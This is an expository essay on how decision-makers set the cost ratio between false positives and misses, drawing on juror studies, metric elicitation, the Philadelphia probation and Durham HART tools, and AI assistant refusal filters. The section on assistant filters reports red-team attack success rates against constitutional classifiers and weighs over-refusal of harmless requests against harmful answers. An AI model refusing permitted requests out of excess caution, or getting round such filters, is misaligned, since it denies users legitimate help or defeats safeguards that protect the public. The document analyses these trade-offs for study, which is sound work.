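In surveys, people state a trade-off directly, and small changes in the question can change their answers. Researchers also infer the trade-off from ratings of outcomes, choices between sets of errors, the votes of people who label training data, or the wording of a rule. If people had an exact cost ratio in mind, all of these methods should recover it, apart from some noise.

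### Stating a standard and computing one

A juror's standard of proof is a threshold, which psychologists can find in two main ways. They can ask how certain of guilt she would have to be to convict, or they can ask her to rate the four possible outcomes, then use expected utility theory to compute the threshold that fits her ratings. Arkes and Mellers (2002), in *Do Juries Meet Our Expectations?*, count this theory among the tools that jurors need.

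Suppose a juror rates acquitting an innocent person at 100, convicting a guilty one at 90, acquitting a guilty one at 30 and convicting an innocent one at 0. By her ratings, a wrongful conviction is 100 points worse than the right verdict on the same person, and a wrongful acquittal is 60 points worse. The cost ratio r is 0.6, so she should convict when she is at least 62.5 per cent certain of guilt. If asked directly how certain she would need to be, she might well say 90 per cent, which implies an r of 0.11.

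Connolly (1987), in *Decision Theory, Reasonable Doubt, and the Utility of Erroneous Acquittals*, reports that the two methods give significantly different thresholds. Connolly attributes the difference to people's lack of clarity about which error is worse, not to the methods. But a rating scale with fixed ends could also contribute. To match a standard of 90 per cent, our juror would have had to rate acquitting the guilty only 11 points below convicting them. Few people who think freeing a criminal is serious would choose so small a gap, even if they thought a wrongful conviction was nine times as bad.

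Psychologists have tested these methods by using them to predict verdicts. Dane (1985), in *In Search of Reasonable Doubt*, had 168 students read a trial transcript and compared four methods. All four did better than chance. The two most accurate were the computation from rated outcomes and a rank-order technique, which sets one threshold for the whole group so that the number of jurors whose probability of guilt is above it matches the number who convict. In *Modeling the Impact of Extralegal Bias and Defined Standards of Proof*, MacCoun (1984) ran a simulated car-theft trial with 321 people and found that the same two methods did significantly better than three ways of asking for a probability directly. MacCoun suggested that people may state a higher standard than they use because it sounds more respectable.

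The rank-order technique uses the verdicts to set the threshold, which gives it an advantage in predicting them, so the success of the rated outcomes is more informative. An agency that wants to know what its threshold should be still can't simply adopt whichever figure best predicts behaviour, because a juror who states a threshold of 90 per cent but convicts at 65 may believe in the higher standard and fail to meet it.

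People can also give different answers to two direct questions about the same standard. In *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt*, Dhami, Lundrigan and Mueller-Johnson recruited 200 employees of a British pharmaceutical company and gave some of them an American definition of reasonable doubt, as proof that would make a reasonable person willing to act in the most important affairs of life. Asked how much proof they would need, these people answered 89 per cent on average. They also rated how well each of 21 percentages, from 0 to 100, could replace the phrase, and the best match averaged 95 per cent.

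This small difference matters because 89 per cent makes a wrongful conviction about 8 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, while 95 per cent makes it about 18 times as bad (calculated from the unrounded averages). The researchers point out that the direct question may elicit the lowest acceptable figure, while the list of percentages may elicit the most typical one. The list also helps anyone studying vague values because it shows how wide a range of percentages one person thinks could fit the phrase.

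### Choosing between tables of errors

An analyst can ask people to choose between two sets of errors instead of asking them for a number. Hiranandani and colleagues introduced this idea, called metric elicitation, in 2019. In *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, Hiranandani (2021) argues that people's absolute judgements are often inaccurate, so they should only have to say which of two classifiers they prefer.

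The analyst starts with a program that gives each case a score. Each threshold produces a table of errors, and the person sees the table but not the threshold. As on the ROC graph, choosing between two classifiers by coin toss gives results between theirs, so the set of achievable tables is convex, meaning it has no dents. The best tables lie along the edge of this set, and each threshold corresponds to a point on that edge.

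If someone values errors at a fixed ratio, the tables along the edge get steadily better for her towards her own threshold and steadily worse beyond it. So if she prefers the table for a threshold of 0.25 to the table for 0.5, her own threshold must be below 0.5. The analyst can discard the thresholds from 0.5 up and ask again about the rest.

Suppose the director of the child-welfare agency has an exact ratio of 13.2, which she doesn't know. Her threshold is 0.070. The table shows five questions about the agency's 10,000 referrals. Each option gives the number of needless investigations, followed by the number of misses.

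| Question | Option A | Option B | Extra needless investigations per extra child found under A | Her choice | Thresholds left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 507 and 756 | 9 and 989 | 2.1 | A | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 2,368 and 361 | 507 and 756 | 4.7 | A | 0 to 0.25 |
| 3 | 4,720 and 126 | 2,368 and 361 | 10.0 | A | 0 to 0.125 |
| 4 | 6,552 and 37 | 4,720 and 126 | 20.6 | B | 0.031 to 0.125 |
| 5 | 4,720 and 126 | 3,363 and 240 | 11.9 | A | 0.031 to 0.094 |

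The midpoint of the final range is 0.0625, a ratio of 15. Each of her answers also sets a limit on r. In question 4 she refuses to accept 20.6 needless investigations to find one more child, and in question 5 she accepts 11.9, so her ratio must lie between 11.9 and 20.6.

A wrong answer can permanently exclude her true threshold from the search. If she misreads question 2 and picks B, and then prefers the table for 0.25 to the one for 0.375, the search discards every threshold below 0.125. It will then settle on a ratio of 7 or less, even if she makes no other mistake. The same mistake in question 3 does no harm, because the next question compares 0.125 with 0.1875, she picks 0.125, and the remaining range, from 0.0625 to 0.1875, still includes her true threshold.

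She is also more likely to make a mistake in question 3, because by her own values the two options differ by only about 750 needless investigations, compared with 3,350 in question 2. Hiranandani's guarantee that the method tolerates noise assumes that people may choose wrongly between two tables they value almost equally, but not between tables they value very differently. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover someone who clicks the wrong button at random.

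### One stable ratio

The search also assumes that the person has a ratio. Suppose the director wants to find as many children as she can with no more than 3,000 needless investigations, because she fears a scandal above that number. She can answer every question without hesitation, and the search will end at a threshold of about 0.104, which implies a ratio of 8.6. But that ratio, like one implied by a staff shortage, doesn't measure her values. An analyst could detect this by repeating the questions with tables from another program, since the same limit would then lead to a different ratio.

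If the director's value is vague and any ratio from 5 to 20 would fit it, she can answer questions 1, 2 and 4 with confidence, because the ratios they test fall outside her range. In questions 3 and 5 she has no reason to prefer either option. If the analyst lets her say so, her three firm answers place her ratio between 4.7 and 20.6, almost exactly the range she believes. If she has to choose, the search will still produce a single number, and readers won't be able to tell that she was guessing.

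People's thresholds may not be stable either. In *The dynamics of reasonable doubt*, Scurich (2012) inferred mock jurors' thresholds at several points in a trial. In three experiments, evidence that made guilt more likely also lowered the threshold for convicting, and evidence that made guilt less likely raised it. The jurors seemed to adjust their standard so that the case felt less close. Those whose thresholds had moved further from the evidence were more confident.

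According to decision theory, the cost of an error shouldn't depend on its probability. If caseworkers behave like these jurors, an agency that infers r from their past decisions will get a figure that varies with the files it includes. Choices between tables of errors avoid this problem because they involve no individual case, but they may therefore fail to predict what the same people do with an actual file.

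### Trying it on people

Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, built the first working version of metric elicitation and tried it on ten well-educated people aged 25 to 28. They fitted a simple model for diagnosing breast cancer to half of a public set of 699 cases and used the other half to work out the errors at each threshold. Participants saw two diagnostic systems' results for 100 patients side by side, as flow charts and bar charts, and clicked on the system they preferred.

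In each round, the program compared five evenly spaced thresholds in four questions, then halved the range. It stopped once the range was narrower than 0.05, which took five rounds. It then showed 15 more randomly chosen pairs, and the researchers checked how often the recovered ratio predicted the participant's choice.

| Participants | Recovered threshold | Cost ratio r | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
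| 2 | 0.031 | 31 | 87% and 100% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 7.0 | 87%, 93% and 93% |
| 3 | 0.141 | 6.1 | 87%, 100% and 100% |
| 1 | 0.328 | 2.0 | 73% |
| 1 | 0.359 | 1.8 | 87% |

All ten thought a missed cancer was worse than a false alarm, and six ended up with a ratio of 6 or 7. On average, the recovered ratio predicted 91 per cent of the test choices. Ali and colleagues warn that, without a baseline, it is hard to know how good this is. Random pairs are often easy to predict. With the agency's software, for example, someone with a ratio of 5 and someone with a ratio of 20 would agree on about five in six comparisons between randomly chosen thresholds. Questions near the recovered threshold would have been a harder test. The test also came immediately after the search, so it doesn't show whether people would make the same choices a week later.

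The highest ratios are much less exact than the lowest, because the search stops when the range of thresholds is about 0.03 wide, wherever that range lies. The ratio could be anywhere from 1.7 to 1.9 for the participant at 0.359, and anywhere from 20 to 63 for the two at 0.031. An agency that expects a high ratio should therefore space the questions evenly on a scale of ratios.

In interviews afterwards, all the participants knew which error was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They agreed that comparing tables was easier than naming a number. This is the best argument for the method, though it doesn't show that people already had a number in mind that their choices revealed. The participants also wanted to know what share of cancers each system found, and wanted a description of what each mistake would mean for a patient. Such descriptions would probably help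 them, but the analyst who writes them could also influence the ratio.

Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues (2025), in *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation*, extend the method to attributes other than classification errors, such as a model's price or speed. For each attribute in turn, their algorithm searches for the rate at which the user would trade it against accuracy on one class. In four tests it recovered the right weights to two decimal places. But both the data and the user were simulated, and the algorithm needed 120 questions for two classes and two extra attributes, and 200 for three of each. At ten seconds a question, 200 questions would take a person more than half an hour.

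The extension also works only if there is a trade-off. If the fastest program were also the most accurate, everyone would choose it, and the analyst could not infer from their choices how much they value speed. Bhateja and colleagues also assume that the analyst knows how much accuracy would be lost for each gain in speed, which is seldom true when an agency is buying software.

### Costs from annotators' votes

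Metric elicitation estimates one ratio for all cases. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, instead give each case its own cost, which they take from the people who labelled it. A classifier has clearly failed if it lets through a comment that all ten annotators called toxic, but either answer is defensible if the annotators split six to four.

They set the cost of misclassifying a case to the absolute value of the natural logarithm of (yes votes + 1)/(no votes + 1). A ten-to-nothing vote gives a cost of 2.4 and a six-to-four vote gives 0.34, so a mistake about the unanimous case counts about seven times as much. To evaluate a classifier, they divide the total cost of the cases it gets wrong by the total cost of all cases. They call the result normalised excess cost, and it equals the ordinary error rate if every case has the same cost.

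On 1.8 million online comments, a simple classifier had an error rate of 5.3 per cent but a normalised excess cost of only 1.8 per cent. Most of its mistakes were on comments that had divided the annotators. For photographs of possibly injured turkeys, the figures were 6.7 and 4.2 per cent. For high blood pressure, the researchers derived costs from the distance to the diagnostic limit of 130 instead of votes, and the figures were 21.7 and 14.8 per cent.

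Using these costs in training helped much less. Weighting each case by its cost reduced the excess cost by 14.5 per cent for the turkeys, increased it by 6.6 per cent for a set of plant photographs, and made little difference for the comments or blood pressure. None of the other methods tested was consistently better than ordinary training. The new measure also ranked classifiers in nearly the same order as the error rate, so it would seldom change which one an agency buys.

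The more basic problem is that agreement may not show how much a mistake matters. Ten caseworkers might all agree that a child has missed a dental appointment and split evenly over whether a bruise came from a fall or a blow. The bruise is harder to judge, but a mistake about it could be far worse.

Decision theory justifies the vote-based cost if the share of votes is treated as the probability that the child is at risk, because the expected loss from a wrong decision then grows as this probability moves away from the threshold. But the vote-based cost is lowest when the annotators split evenly, which is correct only if both errors are equally bad and the threshold is therefore one half. The next table compares the vote-based cost with the expected loss from a wrong decision when r is 10, counted in needless investigations. The two columns use different units, so only their patterns can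 be compared.

| Votes for "at risk", out of 10 | Cost from the votes | Expected loss at r = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 10.0 |

The vote-based measure assigns no penalty for ignoring families on which an agency's caseworkers split evenly. At a ratio of 10, however, ignoring one such family is worse than needlessly investigating four families whom everyone considers safe. Vote margins therefore can't replace r, because they show how clear a case is, but the agency still has to say which mistake is worse.

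The numbers also depend on choices that have nothing to do with values. A unanimous vote of three gives a cost of 1.4 and a unanimous vote of ten gives 2.4, so a case gets more weight if more people vote on it. When Kang and Mussmann used another standard formula for disagreement, the excess cost for the comments fell from 1.8 to 0.9 per cent.

For the plant photographs, they had a language model rate its confidence on a seven-point scale instead of collecting votes. To test this substitute, they compared costs derived from a language model's ratings with costs derived from human votes. The rank correlation was only 0.09 on 500 of the comments and 0.25 on 300 turkey photographs, so a model's confidence poorly predicts even which cases people find hard.

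Kang and Mussmann acknowledge that annotators can agree because they share a bias, and that assigning low costs to errors on ambiguous cases could excuse poor performance on cases that affect marginalised groups. They recommend using diverse annotators and checking whether low agreement is more common for some groups. If nine of ten annotators don't recognise a slur, and the tenth does because they belong to the group it insults, the vote results in a high cost for removing the comment.

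### Values given to a classifier in words

Another approach is to give the classifier the value itself, written in ordinary language. Bang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Enabling Classifiers to Make Judgements Explicitly Aligned with Human Values*, built an early version for detecting sexism. Their model takes a statement of values as input, along with the text to be judged. If a remark assigns men and women different roles, the model should label it sexist when given the statement that both sexes are equally capable in any role, and not sexist when given the opposing statement that biological differences make some roles more suitable for women.

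The researchers wrote two opposing statements for each of 19 kinds of sexism. They used a large language model to generate about 10,000 training examples, then trained much smaller models on them. The best small model correctly labelled 74 per cent of 17,720 test items as sexist, not sexist or not applicable. The large model, given 20 examples and asked to judge the items directly, labelled 55 per cent correctly.

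This was good evidence that one classifier could apply opposing values without retraining. But the test contained no hard cases about values, because the right answer depended only on which statement the researchers had attached and whether it matched the topic. A model could do well by recognising the topic and memorising which statements were permissive, so the score doesn't measure how the model would classify a remark that is only arguably sexist.

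More recent systems accept whole policies. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that read a user's written policy and a piece of content, then output a decision and the reasoning for it. A platform can change its rules by editing the text. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, also from 2025, use written rules to create training data. A language model generates examples from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and the classifiers are trained on them.

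Someone writing such a policy doesn't have to mention a cost ratio, but the classifier still has to decide the doubtful cases. "Flag a family if there is any sign of danger" implies a higher r than "flag a family if a child is clearly in danger". The model's training determines how probable danger must be to meet either wording, so the resulting threshold may be one that neither the policy's writer nor the developer has considered.

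Courts have given jurors written rules of this kind for centuries, and research on jurors suggests that such rules can be unreliable. In a survey described in Judicature's *Legal Standards by the Numbers*, about a third of the judges who responded took proof beyond reasonable doubt to mean 100 per cent certainty, a third said 90 or 95 per cent, and a third said 80. A threshold of 80 per cent implies that a wrongful conviction is only four times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

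Small changes in wording can have large effects. Dhami and colleagues tested a second American definition, which describes reasonable doubt as doubt that would make a reasonable person hesitate to act. With this definition, the average answer to the direct question fell from 89 to 40 per cent. They conclude that this definition lowers the standard and could lead to more wrongful convictions.

However, the question had changed too. These participants had to say how much doubt would make them hesitate to find someone guilty, and someone who answers 40 per cent may mean that she would convict if she were more than 60 per cent certain. That standard is still much lower than 89 per cent, but it implies that a wrongful conviction is one and a half times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. The researchers instead took 40 per cent as the certainty needed to convict, which makes a wrongful conviction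 only two thirds as bad. They can't tell from the number alone which error their participants thought worse.

Numbers seem to convey a standard of proof better than words do. In the experiments that *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions* reviews, people found for the plaintiff less often as the standard became stricter, but only if the instructions expressed it as a probability. Verbal instructions did make a difference in MacCoun's car-theft trial, however, where participants convicted more often when told to go by the balance of evidence than when told to be sure beyond reasonable doubt.

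The same words can also imply different ratios in different settings. Hartsough, Ginther and colleagues (2025), in *A psychometric approach to decision-making thresholds across legal and societal domains*, gave 5,468 people a short story with evidence of a stated strength, from 20 to 100 per cent, and asked for a yes or no decision. The threshold was the strength at which half the participants said yes. When people were told to be sure beyond reasonable doubt, it was 83 per cent in legal stories and 66 per cent in others, such as medical or financial ones. With no instruction, the thresholds were 55 and 36 per cent.

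Part of this gap may come from the stories. The evidence in a medical story might show how likely a patient was to have a disorder. The evidence in a legal story might show how likely the DNA at the scene was to belong to a man called Mark, and participants could accept that and still doubt that Mark was guilty. But the researchers found higher thresholds in legal stories even when they made the costs of the outcomes equal. People may therefore require more proof simply because a decision is a legal one, and an analyst who converts their threshold into a cost ratio would mistake that requirement for a view about the harm of errors.

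An agency could use the same procedure to measure the ratio implied by a written policy. It would group past referrals by how often children in similar cases turned out to be at risk, then find the level of risk at which the classifier flags half the families. It could then rewrite the policy in words that its staff consider equivalent and repeat the test. If one version gave a threshold of 0.12 and the other 0.06, the implied ratios would be about 7 and 16, and the change of wording would alter the decision for about 2,600 of the agency's 10,000 referrals.

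Such a test would also show whether the classifier has a threshold at all. If it flags some families with a risk of 0.05 but not others with a risk of 0.2, the policy may be causing it to consider something besides risk, such as where the report came from, or it may be inconsistent. The agency can check by running the same files through the classifier several times. If the decisions stay the same, the agency can look for features the flagged families share and decide whether it wants them to count.

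## Deployed systems: how costs were chosen and what followed

Researchers got a cost ratio for Philadelphia's probation department by asking its leaders for one, without a survey or an experiment. The leaders revised their answer when they saw how many people it would flag. Police forces, lawmakers and AI companies have had to make the same kind of choice, and most have published less about how they did it.

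### Philadelphia's probation forecasts

The department used to supervise most people on probation the same way, with one 10- to 15-minute meeting a month. Its leaders wanted to spend more time on those who might commit violent crimes. In *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (2012), Barnes and Hyatt describe the software they built for this purpose at the University of Pennsylvania. It classifies a new case as high risk if it predicts a charge of murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual crime within two years. A case is moderate risk if the software predicts only lesser charges in that time, and low risk if it predicts none.

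The statistician Richard Berk supplied the method, which requires officials to set a cost ratio, stating how much worse one error is than the other, before anyone can build a model. The department's leaders chose ten to one, meaning that missing one serious offender was as bad as supervising ten other people too closely. The resulting model flagged far more people than the department could handle, because the department had the staff to treat only about 15 per cent of cases as high risk. After several more attempts, the leaders accepted a model that made 11,700 false positives and 4,468 misses on the data used to build it.

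Barnes and Hyatt recommend the same procedure to other agencies. The agency's leaders, not its statisticians, should name a ratio, which can be rough at first, then study the errors it produces and adjust it. In Philadelphia this meant discarding at least 30 models.

Barnes and Hyatt divide 11,700 by 4,468 and conclude that the leaders considered a miss about 2.6 times as bad as a false positive. But 2.6 is a ratio of errors, while the leaders' figure of ten was a judgment of how much worse a miss is, so the two numbers don't show that the leaders came to care less about misses. The three versions that the department put into use offer a better clue. Barnes and Hyatt tested each version on 15,088 older cases, from 2001, that they hadn't used to build any of the three. The counts here follow from their percentages.

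| Version and start of use | Flagged as high risk | False positives | Misses | False positives per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, March 2009 | 12.0% | 1,410 | 950 | 1.5 |
| B, April 2010 | 13.5% | 1,600 | 910 | 1.8 |
| C, November 2011 | 14.9% | 1,780 | 880 | 2.0 |

Version C found about 70 more serious offenders than version A and produced about 370 more false positives, or between five and six for each additional offender. This is only a rough guide to the ratio the leaders were willing to act on, because the versions also differed in their data and predictors. It is still a better guide than 2.6. If a miss were only 2.6 times as bad as a false positive, the 472 serious offenders version C found would have offset only 1,227 of its 1,781 false positives, so flagging nobody would have been better on these cases.

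The department flagged more people over time mainly because it learned it could handle them. Many of the new high-risk forecasts were for people already under close supervision, and slightly under half of the high-risk caseload was in jail on any given day. The staffing limit also influenced which crimes counted as serious. Adding burglary and simple assault, or looking five years ahead instead of two, would have made the group of actual serious offenders too large to leave room for false positives. A department with the same values but twice the staff might have chosen a different definition and a different ratio.

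Barnes and Hyatt describe a false positive as an unwarranted use of the agency's resources. This leaves out the burden on the person under supervision, who has to attend the extra meetings and risks punishment for missing one. Including that burden would lower r. The Americans in Kang and Wu's survey also accepted fewer false positives than the developers of such tools do.

The errors were more common than the department had reason to expect. Version C seemed to identify 61 per cent of serious offenders in the data used to build it, but it identified only 35 per cent in the 2001 cases. Barnes and Hyatt suggest that the older cases were somewhat different. Another possible reason is that the 119,988 cases in the building data came from only 71,976 people. The method tests each part of the model on cases held back from it, but other cases involving the same people could have been in that part's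 training data.

On the 2001 cases, version C put 57.8 per cent of people in the right group, whereas calling everyone low risk would have been right 63.2 per cent of the time. The department wanted to give up some accuracy to avoid misses, so the lower figure isn't in itself a failure. The National Institute of Justice, which funded the project, said that the models were designed to overestimate risk.

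Barnes and Hyatt also argue that many false positives were only premature. Of those flagged in the 2001 cases, 21 per cent faced a new serious charge within two years and nearly 45 per cent within eight. In the low-risk group, the share rose from 5 to 14 per cent over the same period. A longer follow-up period therefore turns some false positives into correct forecasts and some correct forecasts into misses.

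### Durham's custody tool

Barnes later helped the police in Durham, England, build a similar system, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART). It advised custody officers, who decide what happens to people after an arrest. They built it from about 104,000 custody records from 2008 to 2012, and it sorted suspects into the same three risk groups. Suspects in the moderate group, but not the high-risk group, could join Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme that let them avoid prosecution if they completed it.

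According to Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, the police force decided the cost ratios. Urwin, the force's head of criminal justice, wrote this evaluation as a Cambridge master's thesis supervised by Barnes, so the people who judged whether the errors were acceptable were close to those who had chosen the ratios. The "cost ratio" in the thesis is again a ratio of error counts, with 2.8 high-risk false positives for each miss. Urwin then tested HART on 14,882 custody records from 2013. This table gives the results to the nearest ten.

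| HART's forecast | Serious offence within two years | No serious offence |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 930 | 1,820 |
| Moderate risk | 730 | 6,860 |
| Low risk | 110 | 4,440 |

In the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*, Barnes describes HART as 98 per cent accurate at avoiding the most dangerous error, in which someone predicted to be relatively safe goes on to commit a serious violent offence. The figure is correct for the low-risk group, where only 110 of about 4,550 people were recorded as serious offenders. But HART would have scored 88 per cent by the same measure if it had put everyone in that group. The figure also leaves out another 730 serious offenders whom HART put in the moderate group, where they could have qualified for Checkpoint. Altogether, HART failed to flag 47 per cent of serious offenders.

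The records contain doubtful cases. Urwin examined three of the 110 worst misses. In two, the police arrested the suspect for a sexual offence and took no further action. In the third, a court acquitted the suspect. HART's builders counted all three as serious offenders, so the error figures depend on treating an arrest as proof of an offence.

Between the original data and the 2013 test, the number of false positives per miss fell from 2.8 to 2.2, although nobody had changed the model. Recorded sexual offences were rising steeply at the time, and HART had been trained on data from earlier years. Misses grew faster than false positives overall, but the number of harmless people rated high risk grew relative to the number of serious offenders rated low risk. Urwin's conclusion that HART became more cautious is therefore true of the most extreme errors, but not of errors as a whole. A police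 force that monitors only its error ratio could mistake a change in crime for a change in its own policy.

The campaign group Big Brother Watch objected to the trade-off itself. In *A Closer Look at Experian Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Durham* (2018), it argues that HART labels people high risk too readily, and points out that officers agreed with only 10 per cent of HART's high-risk forecasts. That figure comes from a trial in which officers made their own forecasts for 888 suspects without seeing HART's. The officers rated 6 per cent of the suspects as high risk, while HART rated 15 per cent.

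However, the officers had to say whether they thought a suspect would be arrested for a serious offence, which most people would take to mean "more likely than not". HART flagged a group in which only about a third went on to commit one. The officers and HART could therefore have disagreed about whom to call high risk even if they had estimated the same probabilities. The comparison shows that HART either used a lower threshold than the officers or made higher estimates, but it can't show which.

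Big Brother Watch also doubted that officers would feel free to overrule the software. Hampshire and Thames Valley Police's *DARAT* describes a tool, then in development, for predicting domestic abuse. Officers would probably need more evidence to overrule it by lowering a risk rating than by raising one. Such a rule would raise the effective cost ratio without changing the software, so an auditor who examined only the model would miss it.

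*Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (2018), which the lawyers Oswald and Grace wrote with Urwin and Barnes, proposes a checklist for police algorithms. Forces using it should consider how they would justify a cautious approach to false negatives and the percentages of both kinds of error. The checklist has no item on publishing a cost ratio or saying who chose it.

Durham stopped using HART in September 2020. The force attributed the decision to the work needed to keep the model up to date and within legal and ethical rules, according to Thompson (2022) in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*. Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* says the force stopped using it in 2021. It reports that the force had assessed 12,200 people, many of them more than once, and that 3,292 assessments had given a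 high-risk result. Fair Trials wants governments to ban such tools.

Thompson reports a preliminary comparison by Barnes in which HART's forecasts were right 53.8 per cent of the time and officers' forecasts 52.2 per cent. Neither did much better than calling everyone moderate risk, which would have been right 48 per cent of the time in the 2013 data. Fair Trials calls the result no better than flipping a coin, but a coin is the wrong comparison when there are three groups. One would need HART's errors, the officers' errors and the force's r to know whether HART did better than the officers by the force's own values.

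Thompson adds that HART identified 89.8 per cent of serious reoffenders and officers 81.2 per cent, but these figures probably measure something else. Officers rated 6 per cent of suspects as high risk, and the group of serious reoffenders was twice that size in 2013, so officers couldn't have identified four-fifths of it.

### Thresholds in American law

In Philadelphia and Durham, agencies made these choices themselves. *Requirement 7*, part of a 2019 report by the Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies and non-profit groups, argues that toolmakers shouldn't decide alone how much risk justifies detention. It treats thresholds as policy choices that lawmakers, courts and the public should make together and revisit regularly. If they want fewer people in prison, for example, they should set thresholds that put fewer people in the higher-risk groups.

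California's Senate Bill 10 of 2018 would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments. It described low, medium and high risk only in general words, such as a "significant" level of risk, and left a panel to set the corresponding probability thresholds. The law never took effect, because opponents forced a referendum and voters rejected it in November 2020. Courts in California can still use risk assessment tools, but the panel never set the thresholds.

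The second, the federal First Step Act, became law in December 2018 and remains in force. It requires the attorney general to classify prisoners as having a minimum, low, medium or high risk of reoffending. Prisoners can earn credits by completing programmes, but generally only those in the two lowest groups can use them to leave prison early. The boundary between low and medium risk therefore reflects a judgement about how bad it is to keep someone in prison who wouldn't reoffend, compared with releasing someone who would. Congress named the groups but didn't specify the probabilities that separate them, so the Justice Department had to make that judgement.

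Lawmakers can also set a quota. *“Fair” Risk Assessments* (Green, 2018) describes a 2017 bill, the Pretrial Integrity and Safety Act, that proposed risk assessments as a way to release 85 per cent of defendants before trial. Congress didn't pass it. A court that strictly followed such a target would detain the riskiest 15 per cent, whether the least risky person detained had a 40 per cent chance of reoffending or a 4 per cent chance. A 40 per cent cutoff implies a cost ratio, r, of 1.5, and a 4 per cent cutoff implies a ratio of 24. Lawmakers who agree on a release rate may therefore disagree widely about r without noticing.

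Green's main worry is that algorithms change policy without public debate. Judges are supposed to consider punishment, deterrence and rehabilitation as well as the risk of reoffending, but once a court adopts an algorithm that scores only that risk, they may give it more weight. Officials can also later lower a threshold that reformers set high. Green expects such changes to escape scrutiny because officials can present them as a "technical tweak". As Biddle argued about recidivism tools, a label such as "high risk" already reflects a trade-off that its users may not see.

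Green's example is New Jersey, where some defendants released before trial committed further crimes. The attorney general's office then pressed courts to detain everyone arrested on the same gun charges, whatever their risk scores. This shows that politics can override a risk tool, but the pressure made the news, and it bypassed the scores instead of adjusting a threshold. Philadelphia fits Green's point better, because the department's leaders deliberately adjusted the balance of errors with each new version of the software. The share of cases flagged in the 2001 test rose from 12.0 to 14.9 per cent. Barnes and Hyatt published the change only after the department had made it.

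California is a partial counterexample because its law led to a statewide vote. But voters decided whether to abolish cash bail, not how likely someone must be to commit a crime before a court may detain them.

### Filters and refusals in AI assistants

Companies that run AI assistants have to decide which requests to refuse. A false positive is a harmless request that the assistant refuses, such as a nurse's question about a fatal dose, and a miss is a harmful request that it answers.

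Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, comes unusually close to stating cost ratios. It suggests imagining the same message sent by a thousand different people. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a thousand, or one in a million, could use the answer to harm others. It can grant others even if most senders mean harm, because the answer could do little damage or is very useful to the rest. If "one in a thousand" is read as a threshold, the cost ratio r is 999. For one in a million it is 999,999, and for requests Claude can grant even when most senders mean harm, it is below 1. No single ratio could cover all three, so the company leaves the model to judge which kind a request belongs to. The constitution also says that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, which rules out treating false positives as having no cost.

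Anthropic adds separate filters for a few subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters meant mainly to block help with chemical and biological weapons. An early version was very hard to defeat, but it refused too many harmless requests to be practical. As in Philadelphia, the developers then looked for a less cautious version. In a test with artificial attacks, 86 per cent succeeded without the new filters and 4.4 per cent succeeded with them. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent on such traffic for a newer version.

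These rates can't be turned into an error ratio without knowing how common attacks are, because one is a share of attacks and the other a share of ordinary requests. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with a weapon, and that the filters work as well on these attempts as they did in the test. Out of a million requests, the 2025 filters would stop about eight more harmful answers and refuse about 3,800 more harmless requests, or roughly 470 for each harmful answer prevented. The filters would then be worth using only if r were at least 470, or at least 4,700 if attacks were ten times rarer. Few people would find either number too high for a weapon that could kill thousands, but the same filters would be hard to justify for blocking insulting poems.

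Developers can also reduce the cost of an error instead of choosing between errors. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) explains that the company trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer it safely can, whereas earlier models either complied fully or refused. Someone who asks how a dangerous reaction works might get the general chemistry without quantities or instructions. This helps a student more than a refusal would, and gives a would-be bomb maker less help than a full answer. The approach works best when a partial answer is useful to the student but nearly useless to the bomb maker.

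OpenAI took a similar approach to users' ages. In September 2025 it announced software to estimate whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. When the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT gives the user the more restricted version for teenagers, and adults can regain full access by proving their age. Because adults can correct a false positive, it is less harmful, which justifies a lower threshold for treating someone as a minor. But it is more harmful for adults who have no suitable document or don't want to hand one over.

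Social media companies face the same trade-off with posts. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it had been removing too many. *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* estimated that one or two of every ten removals in the previous month might have been mistakes. Meta said it would use automated searches mainly for illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation, and would require more certainty before removing other posts. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, acknowledged that Meta would catch "less bad stuff" as a result. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, later criticised the company for making the changes hastily and without saying whether it had studied their effects on human rights.

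Both errors moved in the direction Zuckerberg had predicted. Meta reported that mistaken removals in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the share of Facebook views that went to violent and graphic posts rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent to about 0.09 per cent, although Meta attributed part of the increase to people posting more of them. Meta reported the first change as a percentage of an unpublished number of mistakes and the second as a share of views, so outsiders can't work out how many additional violent posts it accepted for each mistake avoided. They can tell which way the company moved r, but can't calculate its value before or after the change.

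### When a decision changes the outcome

Even with complete error counts, we could not work out what would have happened under another cost ratio, because flagging people changes what they do or what others learn about them. Suppose a probation department flags 1,000 people, of whom 400 would commit a serious crime under ordinary supervision, and closer supervision prevents half of those crimes. The department will record 200 serious offenders and 800 false positives. A director with a cost ratio of 3, who would flag people only if their risk was above 25 per cent, would conclude that this group should not have been flagged, because only 20 per cent committed a serious crime. But the group's risk under ordinary supervision was 40 per cent, and closer supervision prevented 200 crimes.

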